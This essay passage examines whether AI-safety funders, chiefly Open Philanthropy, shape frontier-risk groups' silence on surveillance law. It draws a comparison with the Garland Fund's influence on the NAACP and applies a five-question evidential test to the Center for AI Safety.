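Other outlets repeated Politico's findings with their own emphasis. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, since Bordelon found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called the funder "left-wing billionaire-backed". The Washington Examiner, also conservative, linked the same network to support for controls on chip exports to China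 in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Civil liberties groups responded partly by competing for attention. In September 2023 the ACLU, Public Citizen and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about the threat existing AI systems pose to civil rights. Raji thought this loose alliance had far less money and was far less coordinated than the network around Open Philanthropy.

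### Academic critics

Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and encouraging a race to build harmful systems. Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on AI ethics, wrote the piece soon after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

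*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community held together by online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. In its example, an undergraduate joins a student group, reads the forums, takes a job building AI models, and then finds that the same community is influencing companies and governments. People who learned together what to worry about may not count surveillance among their concerns, even if no funder has threatened a grant or formed an opinion on the subject.

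Ahmed and colleagues also describe how FTX's charitable fund strengthened the community with large grants in 2022, then dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt. They write that the community is "still going strong". This is some evidence that one donor's money wasn't all that kept people interested in extinction risk, but it is limited because other donors remained.

The paper got few substantive replies on LessWrong, a forum popular with the people the paper describes. When someone posted its introduction there, commenters discussed how hard the text was to read.

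Another academic argument comes closer to a charge of silence. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf say that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. But academic authors need reviewers' approval to publish, while a nonprofit can post a statement on its own website without it.

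Critics can also object to the focus on extinction without blaming donors. In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want regulators to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how institutions use AI. A rule on agencies' purchases of location data would fit that advice. RAND's reply to Politico applies here too, although an organisation with three policy staff will find it harder to do both than RAND does.

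### Donors' investments in AI companies

Some critics suspect that donors want to protect their investments. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, according to Bordelon, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to Anthropic through its director of AI strategy, who was married to Anthropic's president, and Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board.

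Raji argued that licences for advanced AI, which some Open Philanthropy grantees supported, would protect the leading companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the rules would burden those companies most and spare smaller ones. The spokesperson also said that the money given to OpenAI was a grant, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. The pledge addresses the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

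For surveillance, it isn't clear which way such an investment would push a donor. In 2026 Anthropic fought the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance, and its chief executive proposed closing the data broker loophole. A donor with shares in the company might have welcomed grantees who defended its position, or might have preferred everyone to keep quiet so the company could win back its government contracts. A critic who blames a donor's investment should predict how it would affect grantees before looking at what they did, and check that the donor still owns the shares.

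A commenter in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who argues that many effective altruism institutions avoid funding public campaigns to pause AI development because they want to keep their influence with AI companies. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and has funded groups that want to slow AI down.

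Elmore's reasoning could be adapted to surveillance. A donor who has paid for fellows at the Department of Defense might not want grantees to attack the department's purchases of personal data, in case the department stops accepting fellows. Nobody appears to have produced evidence of this, but someone could look for it in the funder's emails or in what former staff say.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

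The most developed theory of how funders change what a group works on is movement capture, which Francis (2019) defines in *The Price of Civil Rights* as private funders using their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organisations. A funder can tie its money to a new goal or use it to make one of the group's existing goals more prominent. Francis expects this to work best when a group is young or short of money and has few other donors.

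Francis studies the NAACP, which began a national campaign against lynching in 1916. It lobbied for a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House but failed in the Senate. In 1923 it won a Supreme Court case for twelve Black men whom Arkansas had condemned to death in trials dominated by a mob. Its leaders believed that Black Americans needed protection from violence before they could benefit from other rights.

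The Garland Fund began in 1922 with about $1 million from Charles Garland, who had at first refused the inheritance. Its directors were most interested in organised labour and education. Garland told them not to use the money to control grantees' policies, and at first they only responded to applications. Two early grants, totalling about $3,400, supported publicity for the anti-lynching bill.

In May 1929 the directors stopped taking applications and decided to design their own projects. A committee drafted a plan to give the NAACP about $300,000 for a campaign of lawsuits, with only $10,000 for work on lynching. The version the board approved in 1930 offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and no longer included a campaign against racial violence. The offer was more than 90 times the size of the NAACP's legal defence fund in 1924.

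Francis measured the change by reading the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counting how often they mentioned each issue. Racial violence was the most mentioned issue every year until 1931. After that, mentions of education rose sharply.

The two sides negotiated by letter in 1930. The Fund's treasurer scolded Walter White of the NAACP for taking too long over cost estimates. White replied that earlier memos had already covered the costs, and asked the treasurer to say exactly what he wanted. He then sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and told the treasurer not to worry about criticising it. Francis interprets the delay as quiet resistance, though it may also have been ordinary annoyance at a funder that kept asking for the same figures. In either case, White wrote the draft to follow the treasurer's suggestions, so he wasn't setting the agenda alone.

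### How historians dispute the case

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, has argued with Francis about whether the Garland Fund captured the NAACP or the NAACP captured the Fund. Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, reports Witt's view that the NAACP's leaders had subtly turned the Fund's money towards an agenda they already had. Witt has since moved away from that view. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) describes the relationship as "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations and labour organisers learned from each other.

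Several facts make the Fund look less like a donor imposing its will. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader, sat on its board and on the committee that drafted the plan. The board approved the grant by only six votes to five, and its dominant figure, Roger Baldwin, opposed it. Witt (2022), in *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, adds that many directors distrusted courts and that the lawsuits accounted for only 3 percent of the Fund’s lifetime spending.

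The 3 percent figure measures how much the lawsuits mattered to the Fund. It is weak evidence of the Fund's power over the NAACP, which had never received $1,000 or more from a single donor before the Fund. A grant that is small for a large funder can be most of a small group's budget.

In 1924 Johnson gave the Fund five recommendations for helping Black Americans. He put the fight against lynching first, a legal defence fund second, and a fairer share of school money last. Francis can point to that order, while Witt can point out that lawsuits and schools were both on the list six years before the big grant.

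The events after 1930 are also hard to interpret. The stock market crash shrank the grant to about $30,000, yet the NAACP's lawyers continued the campaign until the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. If the NAACP had changed course only to please the Fund, it could have changed back when the money ran out. But the Fund's influence could have outlasted its money, because the grant had already paid for a legal plan, and in 1934 the NAACP hired a full-time lawyer who concentrated on schools.

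Other scholars suggest that the NAACP changed issues to stay solvent. Francis considers this incomplete because it leaves out race: white directors controlled the money, and Black leaders had few other sources. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, a 2025 essay on Witt's book, rejects a different old criticism, that the school cases were a respectable project of "elite lawyers, funded by philanthropy". It does not answer Francis's question about lynching.

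Francis shows convincingly that the Fund influenced the plan. The evidence that the Fund was a principal cause of the NAACP's turn to education is weaker, because the NAACP kept going for so long with so little of the promised money.

### Where the comparison with AI groups holds

Like the NAACP of the 1920s, frontier-risk groups rely on a few donors. Some rely on them more than the NAACP did, since it raised most of its money from members. Coefficient Giving also recruits founders for projects it wants to exist, which is similar to the Garland Fund's later method. Witt concludes from the Fund's records that the committees that reviewed proposals had almost complete control over grants in their subjects. A programme officer at a large AI funder may have similar power over which surveillance proposals are considered.

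The comparison fails on the most important point, because the NAACP had campaigned against lynching for years before the Fund offered money for something else. Most frontier-risk groups began with catastrophic risk as their subject, so they had no surveillance campaign for a donor to redirect. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* dates Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a priority to 2016, seven years before the Center for AI Policy began. A donor that helps create a field can influence its agenda from the start, but that is different from capturing a movement that already has one.

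Race also plays a role in Francis's argument that has no close parallel in AI safety. Many AI donors, grantmakers and group leaders belong to the same community and read the same forums, which makes it harder to tell whether a group is responding to pressure from its funders or simply agrees with them.

Tax law has also changed since the Garland Fund's time. The fund paid for some publicity that urged readers to contact their senators about the anti-lynching bill. A private foundation that did this today would owe tax. The legal scholar David Pozen has suggested that tax changes since 1969 push foundations towards lawsuits. Witt doubts this, because a movement that needs both lawsuits and organising won't drop one when the other becomes cheaper. But he accepts that tax incentives can be decisive when a movement is divided over tactics. So if a frontier-risk group files briefs about surveillance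 but never lobbies, its donors' tax position could be the reason.

### A test for one group's silence

An outsider who suspects that a funder explains a group's silence can ask five questions.

| Question | Answer that points to the funder | Other possible reason for that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was speaking legal and cheap? | Yes | The group chose to stay out |
| Did other groups with the same funder speak? | No | The funder picks groups with similar missions |
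| Did groups with independent money stay silent too? | No | Those groups have broader missions |
| Did the silence predate the grant? | No | New staff changed the group's priorities |
| Do grant terms or testimony mention the subject? | Yes | A witness has a grievance or misread a clause |

An outsider should first check that the group really was silent and that it had a chance to speak. A missing signature on a coalition letter means little if the organisers never invited the group to sign, and a critic could ask them whether they did.

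A group's silence can be weak evidence that its funder limits what it says about surveillance. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20 percent suspicion of such a limit. Suppose also that 95 percent of groups under a limit stay silent, and that 80 percent of other frontier-risk groups do too, because few of them work on the subject. Learning that the group is silent should then raise the suspicion only to 23 percent.

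The outsider might also find an email in which the director withdraws a statement because of the funder. Such evidence might come to light in 10 percent of the cases where a funder is the cause, and misleading evidence of the same kind in 0.5 percent of the others. Finding it would raise the original 20 percent to 83 percent. Failing to find it would lower the 20 percent only to about 18 percent, because most groups keep their emails private. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one document can be stronger evidence than a long list of silent groups, and why a lack of documents doesn't prove that a funder had no influence.

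### The test applied to the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety did not sign the March or June letter on Section 702. Nobody has searched all its other statements, so its silence on that law is still an assumption.

The law doesn't explain the missing signatures. Signing one letter would use hardly any of the Center's lobbying allowance if it has made the 501(h) election, and would be a tiny part of its work if it hasn't. Its sister organisation, the Action Fund, can lobby without a cap and didn't sign either letter.

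The Center might fear losing Open Philanthropy's funding. According to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.2 million in late 2022, an amount equal to almost three quarters of the Center's 2024 budget. But Americans for Responsible Innovation spoke out on Section 702 after receiving a grant from Open Philanthropy. The funder could still treat a lobbying group and a research charity differently.

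The Future of Life Institute, which has independent funding, signed the March letter. This suggests the opposite, but one group is weak evidence.

An outsider could investigate whether the silence predates the grant. The Center had published at least 69 newsletters by early 2026, and a researcher could count mentions of surveillance in them, as Francis counted issues in board minutes. But only material from before late 2022 could show what the Center cared about before Open Philanthropy's grant. No known grant terms or testimony link the Center's choices to a funder.

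Three other explanations need checking. One is that surveillance law falls outside the Center's mission of research and training on large-scale risks from AI. If so, the Center's silence should extend to other present-day disputes, such as copyright and biased hiring software. The Action Fund's 2024 tax filing, which named only an AI safety bill, fits this explanation.

Lack of expertise is a less convincing reason not to sign the coalition's letter. A group would need a surveillance lawyer to write its own proposal for Section 702, but the coalition's lawyers had already written the letter. Staff biographies could show whether the Center had anyone able to judge the letter.

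The Center might also have wanted to avoid offending either party, but Section 702 divides each party internally, as the House vote in June showed. The Center had publicly said that Hegseth exceeded his authority, which was arguably riskier than joining a coalition that included libertarians. That criticism also suggests that the Center was not generally afraid of the administration, although it dealt with a narrow legal point and appeared in a newsletter.

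On this evidence, the Center's mission best explains its silence on surveillance. The Center depends on large grants, so a funder could have influenced it, but no evidence specific to surveillance suggests that one did. That judgement would change if evidence showed that staff had withdrawn a draft statement after talking to Open Philanthropy, or that the Center often joins coalitions on other subjects outside its mission but not on surveillance.

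### What groups and funders could disclose

David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure" of who was behind the Horizon fellowships. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson wouldn't tell Bordelon how much it had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Horizon's director didn't answer when asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. A list of donors would have helped answer that question, but it isn't enough to show whether a group is silent because of its funders.

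A group that wants outsiders to be able to judge it could publish:

- the share of its income that comes from each of its three largest funders, and which legal body pays each grant
- any clause in its grant agreements that limits lobbying, advocacy or public statements
- whether any funder sees its statements before publication
- a dated note on the subjects it stays out of, with its reasons
- a yearly list of the coalition letters it declined to sign, with a one-line reason for each

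The last item would take perhaps an hour a year and would be the most useful for judging silence on surveillance. If the Center for AI Safety had recorded in March 2026 that it declined the Section 702 letter because the subject was outside its mission, a critic could compare that reason with its later decisions. A group that gave the same reason for refusing a privacy letter and then signed one on copyright would need to explain the difference.

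Funders could publish the subjects they won't support and the date of each decision, so that nobody has to ask to learn of a limit like Good Ventures' on conservative AI policy. They could also report how many proposals they received and funded on each subject. If a funder rejected all 12 of its surveillance proposals but accepted a third of the others, applicants would know that the difference needed explaining, even if the report named no one. Donors who own shares in AI companies should disclose them.

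Disclosure has a downside for donors who fear retaliation. A government relations specialist who commented on the Center for AI Policy's appeal for donations thought coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to fund federal policy work, but didn't know whether this had affected any funding decision. A group can partly protect such donors by publishing the terms of its funding without their names. For example, it can state that one foundation supplies 40 percent of its income and that no agreement restricts what it may say.

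None of this would expose a director who never suggests a surveillance statement because a funder might dislike it. Francis could study the NAACP's private dealings with its funder because both organisations had kept their letters and minutes, and archives later opened them to researchers. Frontier-risk groups could give their board papers to a library on condition that it keeps them closed for ten years. Directors who knew historians would read the minutes might also be more willing to record their real reasons, although some would discuss them by phone instead.
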